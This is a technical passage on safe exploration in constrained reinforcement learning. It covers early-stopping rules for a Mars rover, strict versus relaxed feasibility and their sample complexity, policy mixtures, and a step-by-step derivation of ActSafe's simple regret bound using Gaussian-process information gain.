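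The test based on error bands would have kept the rover exploring. If the safety band in the middle cell is three times as wide as $\varepsilon_g$, the rover needs roughly nine times as many measurements there to narrow it to $\varepsilon_g$, because averaging $n$ measurements reduces random error only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

Wachi and Sui prove that a rover that stops exploring when the ES² test passes still gets a near-optimal policy. They do not bound in advance how long this test may take to pass, but the ordinary test still runs and ends exploration if it passes first. As they define it, the optimistic region grows by at most one step per round, so an early ES² test could miss a rewarding cell farther away. A designer can avoid this by computing the full region before running the test.

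ES² can be slow because it treats every uncertain cell as safe, however unlikely that is. A practical version, P-ES², multiplies the value of each move by the probability that the cell it leads to is safe. In the first version of the grid, the uncertain cell could be worth 9 per step. If it is safe with probability 0.9, P-ES² applies that factor again at every step the rover stays there, which cuts the value from 90 to about 43. That is less than 60, so exploration stops. It would continue only if the probability exceeded 0.95. But the cell is either safe or not, and if it is safe and worth 9, the rover has given up a third of its possible reward. This is why P-ES² has no guarantee of near-optimality. Neither version affects safety, because the rover only enters certified cells.

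Wachi and Sui tested the rules on real Mars terrain, on a grid of 40 by 30 cells with made-up rewards. They compared the total reward with that of a rover that knew all slopes and rewards from the start:

| Method | Share of the full-knowledge reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| An earlier method that seeks reward while it explores | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
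| An earlier method that only expands the safe region | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the two-phase design did worse (0.49) than the method that mixed exploration with reward-seeking, and with early stopping it did much better (0.78). The stopping rule was the only difference between the two versions. The table has one figure per method for a single map, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other terrain.

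ES² requires some information about the reward during exploration, so it can't be used in SWEET, where the learner receives the reward only after exploration ends. A region large enough for one reward may be too small for another. If the mission changes and the uncertain cell becomes valuable, the rover has to start exploring again.

### Which policy looks best

Once exploration ends, the learner has to rank policies whose rewards it knows only approximately. Suppose three policies have passed the cost test:

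| Policy | Estimated reward | Possible error | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 11.5 |

The theoretical version of ActSafe would choose A, which has the highest reward under the worst plausible model. SWEET would choose B, which has the highest estimated reward. The practical version of ActSafe uses optimistic reward estimates and would choose C.

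Pessimism makes sense if the choice is final, since A is sure to earn at least 6.5. Optimism makes sense if the learner can still switch policies, because running C will show whether it earns 11.5. The choice of rule hardly matters after thorough exploration. If every error is at most 0.1, each of the three rules picks a policy within 0.2 of the best one that passed.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

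The cost of the final policy is uncertain too, so the designer must decide whether it may exceed the budget $d$ slightly. Both relaxed and strict feasibility require the policy to earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, but relaxed feasibility allows a cost of up to $d + \varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no more than $d$. Relaxed feasibility is enough if a budget of 25 collisions is only a round number, since an average of 25.5 does little harm, but a legal limit on emissions requires strict feasibility.

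To meet a strict budget with imperfect estimates, the planner has to aim below it. SWEET lowers the budget by a different amount for each policy, according to that policy's error. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, lower it by the same amount for all policies. How much reward this gives up depends on

$$\zeta = \max_\pi\,\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big),$$

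the gap between the budget and the cost of the cheapest policy. (SWEET's $\Delta$ is the same gap for the exploration budget, on a scale where no total exceeds 1.)

Suppose the planner lowers the budget by $g$. The best policy may now be too expensive, but the learner can mix it with the cheapest policy, as in the proof for SWEET. If the cheapest policy has a weight of $g/\zeta$, the mixture costs at most $d - g$. If each step earns at most 1, an episode earns at most $T$, so the mixture gives up at most $gT/\zeta$. Liu and colleagues choose

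$$g = \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2T},$$

which limits this loss to $\varepsilon/2$ and leaves the other half of $\varepsilon$ for other errors.

For strict feasibility in an episode of 20 steps with $\zeta = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the planner lowers the budget by 0.1, and its errors in estimating cost must not exceed that 0.1. In the relaxed case, Liu and colleagues raise the budget by $\varepsilon/2 = 0.5$, which leaves another 0.5 for errors before the cost exceeds $d + \varepsilon$. Strict feasibility therefore requires estimates five times as precise, which takes 25 times as much data.

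The rates that Liu and colleagues prove show the same ratio. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column is for 100 states, 4 actions and the values above:

| Requirement | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.2 million |
| Strict feasibility | $SAT^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 80 million |

The ratio is $T^2/\zeta^2$, which here is $400/16 = 25$. If the policy with the lowest constraint cost were only 0.4 below the budget, the ratio would be 2,500 and the strict case would take 8 billion episodes.

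No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for learning without any constraint when the dynamics may change from step to step, so a learner that may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ needs almost no extra data because of the constraint. The strict rate matches a lower bound that holds even for learners that can sample any state and action, as in a simulator.

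Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find a similar gap for machines that run without a break, such as a network of sensors. These problems have no episodes, so the reward and the constraint are averages per step over the long run. Let $W$ be the sum of two bounds that the designer has to supply. One limits how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost in the long run. The other limits how long a policy takes, on average, to reach the states that it will keep returning to. The learner needs about

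$$\frac{SAW}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{samples for relaxed feasibility and}\ \frac{SAW}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{for strict feasibility.}$$

Since $\zeta$ is now a gap per step, strict feasibility again takes 25 times as many samples when $\zeta$ is 0.2. Both rates require an extra assumption about how much a policy's results vary. Wei, Li and Yang also prove that the factor of $1/\zeta^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

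The known bounds increase further with several constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives a bound that grows in proportion to the number of constraints in the relaxed case and to its cube in the strict case, so going from one constraint to three multiplies the bound by 3 or 27, respectively. The number of samples actually needed may be lower, since the relaxed bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues depends only logarithmically on the number of constraints, although it has an additional factor of $S$.

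Buckley and colleagues, like Wei, Li and Yang, sample every state-action pair equally often in a simulator and then plan, which is explore-then-commit without any safety during exploration. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has no separate exploration phase. In every episode it plans for reward, with a bonus for uncertain actions, and learns from the result. It also estimates costs optimistically, so it may exceed the budget in individual episodes. Its 80 million episodes for strict feasibility are therefore not an estimate of how many a learner would need if it had to stay safe throughout.

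### Committing to a mixture of policies

All three algorithms return a mixture, a list of policies from which the user draws one at random. They build it during planning by repeatedly finding the policy that maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. They raise $\lambda$ if that policy exceeds the budget and lower it if the policy stays below the budget. After many rounds, the mixture contains all the policies they found, each with equal probability.

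The robot from the first section was limited to one collision and could take the middle route, with a reward of 10 and three collisions, or the wall route, with a reward of 4 and none. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision, the middle route is worth $10 - 3\lambda$, so the planner prefers it when the penalty is below 2. Each round on the middle route exceeds the limit by 2 and raises the penalty, while each round on the wall route stays 1 below the limit and lowers the penalty by half as much. The penalty settles around 2, and the planner picks the middle route in about a third of the rounds. This mixture averages a reward of 6 and one collision, which is the best possible result, though no fixed penalty would have made the planner choose it.

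A user runs the mixture by drawing a policy before each episode, so over hundreds of episodes the average number of collisions will be close to 1.

A machine that runs continuously does not benefit from this averaging. In the setting of Wei, Li and Yang, the user draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. A robot that draws the middle route will exceed the budget for as long as it runs, so the constraint holds only on average over the possible draws. That may be acceptable for the owner of a large fleet, but it offers little protection to people who work next to one robot.

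Liu and colleagues' final mixture includes the policies from all episodes. Early policies may perform poorly or exceed the cost budget, but good later ones outweigh them in the average. The strict guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, so some policies in it may have costs above $d$, and a designer who needs each policy to be safe can't rely on it. SWEET instead chooses a single policy that passes the cost test. That policy may still choose actions randomly, but its own expected cost is within the budget.

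### Learning after the switch

The practical version of ActSafe doesn't settle on a fixed policy or mixture. After $n^*$ episodes, As and colleagues replace the search for information with a search for reward:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n} J_r(\pi,f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi,f) \le d.$$

The cost test stays the same after the switch, so the learner is no less cautious. It updates the model and plans again after each episode because, according to As and colleagues, a model from pure exploration often needs more data about the states that matter for the task.

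Continued learning makes an early switch less harmful, but doesn't always undo the harm. If the learner has already certified a good policy as safe and only underestimates its reward, optimism will lead it to try that policy. If the good policy hasn't yet passed the cost test, the learner can get stuck, as in the wall-and-rug example from the previous section.

### Signs of stopping too early or too late

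The reward alone doesn't show whether exploration was long enough, because nobody knows the best possible reward. The learner's own estimates are more informative. Several signs suggest that it stopped too early:

- The set of certified policies was still growing in the last exploration episodes.
- Rewarding policies fail the cost test because of their error and not their estimate. With a budget of 10, a policy with an estimated cost of 8 and an error of 3 deserves more data, while one with an estimated cost of 14 and the same error doesn't.
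- Small changes in the data lead the planner to choose a very different policy.

If rewards or costs after the switch fall outside the predicted error bands, the model is probably miscalibrated. More episodes won't help much unless the designer also corrects the bands.

Exploration has probably gone on too long if the planner would have chosen the same policy many episodes ago, or if the only remaining uncertainty is about states that no worthwhile policy visits. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP kept exploring such states in its Mars experiment.

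A learner that knows the reward function can combine these signs into one number by extending the idea behind ES² to policies. With $f$ ranging over the plausible models, it computes

$$\max_{\pi:\ \min_f J_c(\pi,f)\,\le\, d}\ \max_f J_r(\pi,f)\ -\ \max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\ \min_f J_r(\pi,f).$$

The learner can decide when to stop exploring by comparing two values. The first is the highest reward that any possibly safe policy could earn, and the second is the reward that the best certified policy is sure to earn. If the model is calibrated, the learner loses at most the difference by committing to that certified policy now. With values of 11.5 and 6.5, it could be missing up to 5 per episode and should probably continue exploring. With values of 7.2 and 7.0, it could be missing at most 0.2 per episode and can stop.

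ActSafe's learner knows the reward function, so in principle it could use this difference instead of a fixed $n^*$. But the two maximisations are hard to compute in continuous problems, and the difference may never become small. If the best policy lies in a separate group of safe policies that the learner can't reach from its seed, the first maximum stays high however long exploration lasts, so the designer still needs to limit the number of episodes.

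## How a simple regret bound is derived

As and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of exploration episodes is enough for ActSafe. After $n^*$ episodes the learner commits to a policy $\hat\pi$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J_r(\pi^\circ) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

This bounds simple regret against a weaker comparison policy than usual. The comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ is the best policy the learner can reach from its safe seed in $m$ rounds of expansion, which may not be the best safe policy $\pi^*$.

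A model's errors affect the prediction for a policy only where that policy goes, and ActSafe always runs the certified policy with the highest estimated model uncertainty. If the uncertainty were still high for some certified policy after many episodes, the robot would have collected a lot of information in each of them, but the total information available is limited. The proof uses this limit to bound the number of episodes needed. It keeps the assumptions of ActSafe's safety proof, including a calibrated Gaussian process and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the formulas, $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to constants that do not depend on $T$, $\varepsilon$ or the number of episodes".

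### From model error to reward error

Let $f$ be any plausible model and $J_r(\pi,f)$ the reward it predicts for a policy $\pi$. To compare this with the real reward $J_r(\pi)$, imagine an episode in which the robot moves in the real world for $t$ steps and in the model from then on. Call its expected reward $H_t$. An episode entirely in the model gives $H_0 = J_r(\pi,f)$, and one entirely in the real world gives $H_T = J_r(\pi)$, so

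$$J_r(\pi,f) - J_r(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (H_t - H_{t+1}).$$

The episodes behind $H_t$ and $H_{t+1}$ differ in a single move. From the same real state $s_t$, the next state comes from the model in one case and from reality in the other. Both times it follows a bell curve of width $\sigma$, centred on $f(s_t,a_t)$ or on $f^*(s_t,a_t)$. If the centres are close together compared with $\sigma$, the curves almost coincide, and so does the expected reward from the rest of the episode. That reward is at most $TR_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for one step. Hence

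$$|H_t - H_{t+1}| \le T R_{\max}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\min\Big\{\frac{\|f(s_t,a_t)-f^*(s_t,a_t)\|}{\sigma},\,1\Big\}.$$

Both $f$ and $f^*$ lie inside the error band around the best guess, so they are at most $2\beta_n\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|$ apart. Adding up the steps gives

$$|J_r(\pi,f) - J_r(\pi)| \le \frac{2\,T R_{\max}\,\beta_n}{\sigma}\, W_n(\pi), \qquad W_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big).$$

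$W_n(\pi)$ is the model's total uncertainty along the route the robot actually takes under $\pi$. The bound given by As and colleagues has the factor $1+\sqrt{d_s}$ instead of 2, where $d_s$ is the number of state coordinates. The same bound holds for the cost, with the highest cost per step, $C_{\max}$, in place of $R_{\max}$.

The bound is useful only if the model is very accurate. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with rewards of at most 1, the noise is 0.1, $\beta_n = 2$, and the model's uncertainty is 0.001 at every step. Then $W_n(\pi) = 0.02$, and the predicted reward could be off by 16 out of 20. To reduce the error to 1, the uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.00006. The requirement is this strict because the bound has to cover the case where every small misprediction ruins the rest of the episode, which seldom happens in practice.

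### Why no certified policy can stay uncertain

The learner needs a small error for every certified policy, including those it has never run. Take a block of $N$ exploration episodes and a policy $\pi$ that the learner had certified before the block began. In a Gaussian process, more data never increase the standard deviation, so $W(\pi)$ at the end of the block is at most its average over the block. ActSafe also never removes a policy from its safe set, so it could have run $\pi$ in any of these episodes. It ran some other policy $\pi_i$ in episode $i$ only because that one looked at least as uncertain under the most favourable plausible model, $f_i$. Therefore

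$$W_{\text{end}}(\pi) \le \frac1N\sum_{i} W_i(\pi) \le \frac1N\sum_{i} W_i(\pi_i, f_i),$$

where $W_i(\pi_i,f_i)$ is the uncertainty that the robot would meet if $f_i$ were true.

The robot may meet less uncertainty than that. Perhaps $f_i$ let it slide to an unfamiliar corner that it cannot reach in reality. The bound on reward error limits this disappointment too, since its proof works for any bounded quantity that adds up over the steps, and uncertainty is one. The gap between the imagined and the real total is $\lesssim T\beta_i W_i(\pi_i)$. With $\beta$ for the value at the end of the block, where it is largest,

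$$W_{\text{end}}(\pi) \lesssim \frac{T\beta}{N}\sum_{i} W_i(\pi_i).$$

The right-hand side includes only routes the robot took, because the learner plans optimistically. If it had planned with its best-guess model, $\pi$ might have seemed uninformative only because that model was wrong about it. Ruling this out would require an error bound for $\pi$, which is proportional to $W_i(\pi)$, so the argument would be circular.

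### Information gain

The next task is to show that the robot cannot keep meeting high uncertainty. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, introduced the tool for this when they studied how to find the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements. They define the information gain of a set of observations $y$ about a function $f$ as

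$$I(y;f) = H(y) - H(y\mid f),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term counts all the unpredictability of the observations. The second counts what would remain if one knew $f$, which is pure noise. The difference is what the observations reveal about $f$. For a Gaussian process it equals

$$I(y;f) = \tfrac12\log\det\big(\mathbf{I} + \sigma^{-2}\mathbf{K}\big),$$

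with $\mathbf{K}$ the matrix of similarities between the observed pairs of state and action.

Similar observations repeat each other. With a kernel value of 1 for identical pairs and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives:

| Number of observations | All of the same pair | All of pairs with no similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 120 |

The maximal information gain $\gamma_n$ is the largest information gain that any choice of observations in $n$ episodes could give. It is the same quantity as $\gamma_{nT}$ in the formula for $\beta_n$, where the subscript counts steps instead of episodes. As *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) notes, it depends on the kernel and not on the data points, so a designer can bound it before the robot moves.

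Finding the most informative set of points is NP-hard, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that a learner that always measures where its standard deviation is largest gets at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum possible information. This works because an observation adds less information the more the learner already knows. ActSafe applies a similar rule to whole routes instead of single points.

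The link to the proof is that information adds up one observation at a time:

$$I(y;f) = \tfrac12\sum_{i}\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{i-1}^2(x_i)}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_{i-1}(x_i)$ is the uncertainty about the pair $x_i$ just before the robot tries it. Every visit to an uncertain pair adds a large term, and the total cannot exceed $\gamma_n$. Since the initial uncertainty is at most $\sigma_0$, each logarithm is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma_{i-1}^2(x_i)$, so the sum of the squared uncertainties is $\lesssim \gamma_n$.

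ActSafe updates its model only between episodes, which weakens this slightly. A robot that spends all $T$ steps of an episode in one unfamiliar spot counts the same ignorance $T$ times, so the sum of squares over the block is $\lesssim T\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the maximal information gain at the end of the block. An average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares. For the $NT$ steps of the block this means

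$$\frac1N\sum_i W_i(\pi_i) \lesssim \frac1N\sqrt{NT\cdot T\gamma} = T\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{N}}.$$

(Strictly, the $W_i$ are expectations, and the inequality holds for those as well.) Together with the factor $T\beta$ for optimism, every policy certified before the block satisfies

$$W_{\text{end}}(\pi) \lesssim T^2\beta\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{N}}.$$

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the uncertainty.

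### Enough episodes for an error of ε

The reward error of a certified policy is $\lesssim T\beta\, W_{\text{end}}(\pi)$, so it is

$$\lesssim T^3\beta^2\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{N}}.$$

Setting this to at most $\varepsilon$ and solving for the number of episodes gives

$$\frac{N}{\gamma\beta^4} \gtrsim \frac{T^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

After a block of this length, every plausible model predicts, to within $\varepsilon$, the reward and the cost of every policy certified before the block.

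The high powers of $T$ and $\beta$ come from using worst-case bounds repeatedly. The factor $T\beta$ enters twice before squaring, once when model error is converted to reward error and once to account for optimism. The third factor of $T$ comes from summing uncertainty over the steps of an episode.

### Repeating the argument for m expansions

Accurate cost predictions let the learner certify new policies. ActSafe adds $\pi$ to its safe set if some certified neighbour $\pi'$ has a worst-case cost that, together with the distance $D(\pi,\pi')$, fits into the budget $d$. After the block, the worst-case cost of $\pi'$ is at most its true cost plus $\varepsilon$. The learner has therefore added every $\pi$ for which

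$$J_c(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d - \varepsilon.$$

This condition involves only true costs, so it no longer depends on the learner's observations. As and colleagues use it to define the reachable set. They start with the safe seed, $\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{S}_0$, and form $\mathcal{R}_m$ by adding to $\mathcal{R}_{m-1}$ every policy that meets the condition for some $\pi'$ in $\mathcal{R}_{m-1}$. Each block of episodes lets the learner certify at least the next set in this sequence, so after $m$ blocks it has certified all of $\mathcal{R}_m$. It still has little information about the policies it added last, so it needs one more block to predict their rewards.

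This makes $m+1$ blocks. With all constants, the condition in the theorem is that $n^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{(m+1)\,T^6C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d_s\sigma_0^2}{\log(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2)}.$$

The constant $C$ grows with the number of coordinates and with the largest reward, cost or initial uncertainty.

One inequality in this step of the written proof is in the wrong direction, because it replaces the information gain at a later episode with the smaller one at $n^*$. The result still holds, which can be shown by dividing the $n^*$ episodes into $m+1$ equal blocks. Each block ends no later than episode $n^*$, so its $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are at most $\gamma_{n^*}$ and $\beta_{n^*}$, and the condition guarantees that every block is long enough.

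### Committing to the best worst case

The learner now picks the certified policy with the highest reward under the worst plausible model:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_{n^*}}\ \min_f J_r(\pi,f).$$

The best policy in the reachable set, $\pi^\circ$, is among the candidates, and two lines finish the proof:

$$J_r(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \min_f J_r(\hat\pi,f) \ \ge\ \min_f J_r(\pi^\circ,f)$$
$$\ge\ J_r(\pi^\circ) - \varepsilon.$$

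The real dynamics are one of the plausible models, so $\hat\pi$ earns at least its worst-case return over those models. That return is at least as high as the worst case for $\pi^\circ$, because the learner chose the policy with the best worst case. Every plausible model predicts the return of $\pi^\circ$ to within $\varepsilon$, so $\hat\pi$ earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than $\pi^\circ$.

The argument requires an accurate reward prediction for $\pi^\circ$ but not for $\hat\pi$. This helps because the learner may have certified some policies only in the last few episodes, when it still had little information about their rewards. Overestimating the reward of such a policy can't mislead a learner that chooses policies by their worst-case reward.

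Only this last step uses the reward function. The earlier steps hold simultaneously for all reward functions with values between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so the same exploration data can be used for any later task with such a reward function, as in reward-free exploration. The budget and the cost function must stay the same, because they determine which policies the learner certifies.

### How the requirement grows

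The condition limits $n^*/(\gamma\beta^4)$, and with all other terms fixed this ratio has to grow as follows:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Error $\varepsilon$ halved | 4 |
| Steps $T$ doubled | 64 |
| Expansions raised from 9 to 19 | 2 |
| State coordinates raised from 4 to 16 | about 31 |

The number of episodes grows faster than the ratio because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ also increase with $n$. For example, if $\gamma\beta^4$ grows like $n^{3/5}$, the ratio grows only like $n^{2/5}$, and quadrupling the ratio takes 32 times as many episodes.

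Putting numbers into the formula would not give a reliable training time. In the theorem, As and colleagues define $C$ without the noise level, but in the proof they divide it by $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the fourth power turns this difference into a factor of 10,000. The derivation supports the version in the proof.

The formula also depends on the units of reward. Counting in cents instead of euros makes $R_{\max}$ and $\varepsilon$ 100 times as large without changing the task, but $C^4/\varepsilon^2$ can grow by a factor of 10,000. This happens because the proof uses one constant for both the size of the rewards and the size of the initial uncertainty. Using separate constants would remove the effect.

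Even so, the bound improves on the one for OPAX, the unconstrained algorithm on which ActSafe builds. Sukhija and colleagues show that a policy planned from OPAX's data is near-optimal once $n/(\gamma\beta^6)$ exceeds a multiple of $T^{11}/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the requirement by 16 and doubling $T$ multiplies it by 2,048. OPAX maximizes information gain, which is proportional to the squares of the uncertainties when they are small. Its proof therefore bounds a squared uncertainty first and takes a square root at the end, which weakens the bound. ActSafe adds up the uncertainties themselves, so its proof doesn't need the square root.

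### When no finite n* exists

More episodes increase $n$, but they also increase $\gamma_n$ and $\beta_n$. The theorem is useful only if $n$ grows faster than $\gamma_n\beta_n^4$. Sukhija and colleagues note that $\beta_n$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ for Gaussian processes, so $n/(\gamma_n\beta_n^4)$ behaves like $n/\gamma_n^3$.

The rougher the dynamics the kernel allows, the faster $\gamma_n$ grows. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) derives upper bounds on $\gamma_n$ for two common kernels. The squared exponential kernel describes very smooth functions, and the Matérn kernel describes functions that are rougher for smaller values of its parameter $\nu$. The table adds the linear kernel for comparison. Its last column is for a pendulum with $d_x = 3$ inputs (angle, speed and motor torque) and ignores constants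 and, for the Matérn kernel, logarithms.

| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_n$ | $n$ stays above $\gamma_n^3$ from about |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d_x\log n$ | 30,000 |
| Squared exponential | $(\log n)^{d_x+1}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$ | $n^{d_x/(2\nu+d_x)} = n^{3/8}$ | never |

For the Matérn kernel, $\gamma_n^3$ grows more slowly than $n$ only if $\nu > d_x$. With $\nu = 5/2$ and three inputs, it grows like $n^{9/8}$, so the ratio shrinks as the robot explores, and no number of episodes satisfies the condition if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Sukhija and colleagues explicitly assume a finite $n^*$ in their lemma for OPAX. The ActSafe theorem refers to "the smallest integer" that meets its condition, which implicitly assumes that one exists.

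A tighter upper bound on $\gamma_n$ has already widened the range of usable kernels. With the older bound by Srinivas and colleagues, the proof would have needed $\nu > d_x(d_x+1)$, which for the pendulum means $\nu > 12$ instead of $\nu > 3$. Tightening the bound further would gain little, since Vakili and colleagues' bound for the Matérn kernel matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

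The robot may still learn even when the proof gives no $n^*$. For the pendulum with $\nu = 5/2$, the bound on $W(\pi)$ is of order $\beta\sqrt{\gamma/n}$, which behaves like $\gamma/\sqrt n$, so the uncertainty along every certified route goes to zero. The reward bound multiplies this uncertainty by another $\beta$, however, and the error band widens fast enough to offset the decrease.

### How far the comparison policy can be from the best one

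Suppose $n^*$ is finite and the robot has explored for that long. The guarantee then concerns $\pi^\circ$, and how good $\pi^\circ$ is depends on $\varepsilon$ and $m$. Take a budget of 10 and four ways of crossing a room, each of them a close neighbour only of the ones next to it in the table:

| Policy | Reward | True cost | Distance from the policy above | True cost of the policy above, plus distance |
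|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (the seed) | 3 | 4 | | |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Fast | 8 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Very fast | 10 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the sum in the last column must be at most 9. One expansion reaches the medium policy and two reach the fast one. No number of expansions reaches the very fast policy, although it is safe. The theorem guarantees a reward of at least $8 - 1 = 7$, while the best safe policy earns 10, so the shortfall from the true optimum can be three times $\varepsilon$.

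With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit rises to 9.5, a third expansion reaches the very fast policy, and the guarantee also becomes 9.5. A smaller $\varepsilon$ thus gives more accurate predictions and a larger reachable set. However, the smaller error quadruples the ratio, and the extra expansion increases it by another third.

The learner can exceed these guarantees and certify policies outside the reachable set if its predictions are better than the proof requires. It does not need to know $m$. However, no choice of $\varepsilon$ lets it cross the gaps between separate groups of safe policies.

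The number of expansions can be very large. In the earlier example with 20 steps, changing every action by 0.001 corresponded to a distance of about 4. If the certified policies keep roughly that much room below the budget, the learner needs about 500 expansions to change its actions by 0.5. For small changes, the distance grows roughly in proportion to $T^2$. Doubling the episode length therefore also quadruples $m$ if the room below the budget stays the same, and the factor of 64 becomes about 256.

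### A second route, through cumulative regret

A designer can also start from an algorithm that pursues reward in every episode. Suppose its cumulative regret after $N$ episodes is at most $a\sqrt N$ for some constant $a$. If the learner then commits to one of its past policies at random, its expected simple regret is the average

$$J_r(\pi^*) - \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N J_r(\pi_n) = \frac{R(N)}{N} \le \frac{a}{\sqrt N}.$$

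This is at most $\varepsilon$ when $N \ge a^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $a = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that takes 2,500 episodes. The proof is one line long because the difficult steps are in the proof of the bound on $R(N)$.

Liu and colleagues obtain their rates for relaxed and strict feasibility in this way. Averaging also works for the constraint. If the costs of the $N$ policies exceed the budget by $b\sqrt N$ in total, the mixture exceeds it by $b/\sqrt N$. For strict feasibility, their learner plans with a budget lowered by $g$, so the bound on the total excess becomes roughly $b\sqrt N - gN$. With $b = 20$ and $g = 0.1$, this bound reaches zero after 40,000 episodes.

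Individual policies in the mixture can still violate the constraint, because others that stay below the limit offset them in the total. But if the algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode, each policy is safe by itself.

Liu and colleagues measure regret against $\pi^*$ rather than the best reachable policy. They can do this because their learner is allowed to exceed the budget while it learns, so it does not have to approach $\pi^*$ through a chain of certified neighbouring policies.

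A guarantee on the average shortfall is weaker for someone who draws a single policy and keeps it. If no policy in the mixture earns more than $\pi^*$, an expected shortfall of $\delta\varepsilon$ ensures that the drawn policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the expected shortfall must be one twentieth of $\varepsilon$. If regret grows like $\sqrt N$, this takes 400 times as many episodes as an expected shortfall of $\varepsilon$. Srinivas and colleagues observe that the best choice made so far is never worse than the average, but the learner cannot simply pick that choice, because it never observes its regret and observes rewards only with noise.

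Srinivas and colleagues show that the average regret in their problem falls like $\beta\sqrt{\gamma/N}$, where $\beta$ is again the width of the error band. ActSafe's uncertainty falls at the same rate, apart from powers of $T$. In both cases, a learner that kept making large mistakes or finding large uncertainty would gain more information than the kernel allows.

If the average of many shortfalls is small and none is negative, most of them must be small. The reverse inference fails because simple regret is the shortfall of a single policy, which the learner may never have run before it committed. A designer who knows that this shortfall is small cannot infer anything about the others.

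ActSafe illustrates the gap between simple and cumulative regret because its exploration ignores the reward. Suppose the robot spends $n^*$ episodes exploring the edges of a room. During those episodes, it may earn almost as much as the best policy if the reward is for staying near the walls, but nothing if the reward is for standing in the middle. The theorem gives the same $\varepsilon$ in both cases, and it bounds the loss during exploration only by the trivial $TR_{\max}$ per episode. Similarly, an earlier analysis of pure exploration with Gaussian processes gave sharp bounds on the quality of the final decision, but Srinivas and colleagues write that its method would not lead to bounds on cumulative regret.

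## How much reward the exploration phase costs

ActSafe's simple regret bound covers only the policy that the learner commits to after exploring. It excludes the losses during exploration, which the robot's owner also bears. An explore-then-commit learner loses reward in three ways compared with a learner that knew the best safe policy from the start.

During exploration, an explore-then-commit algorithm chooses policies for the information they provide, so any reward they earn is incidental. When it commits, it ranks policies by their worst case, so it may pass over a slightly better policy whose value is less certain. It may also never certify some good policies as safe, because their costs are too close to the budget or because they belong to a separate group that it can't reach.

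Suppose the best safe policy earns a reward of 10 per episode, and the best policy the learner can certify as safe earns 8. The learner explores for 20 of 100 episodes, earning 3 in each, and then commits to a policy that earns 7.5 per episode.

| Source of loss | Loss per episode | Episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes spent on information | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Pessimism in the final choice | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
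| Better policies never certified | 2 | 80 | 160 |

The first total stops growing when exploration ends, while the other two grow with every later episode and would reach 490 and 1,960 over 1,000 episodes. Longer exploration reduces the loss from pessimism, but it helps with uncertified policies only if they are excluded because of uncertainty.

### A bound on the total loss

Let $G$ be the largest possible loss in one episode. If the learner explores for $n^*$ of $N$ episodes and its final policy then falls short by at most $\varepsilon$, its total loss is at most

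$$n^*G + (N-n^*)\,\varepsilon.$$

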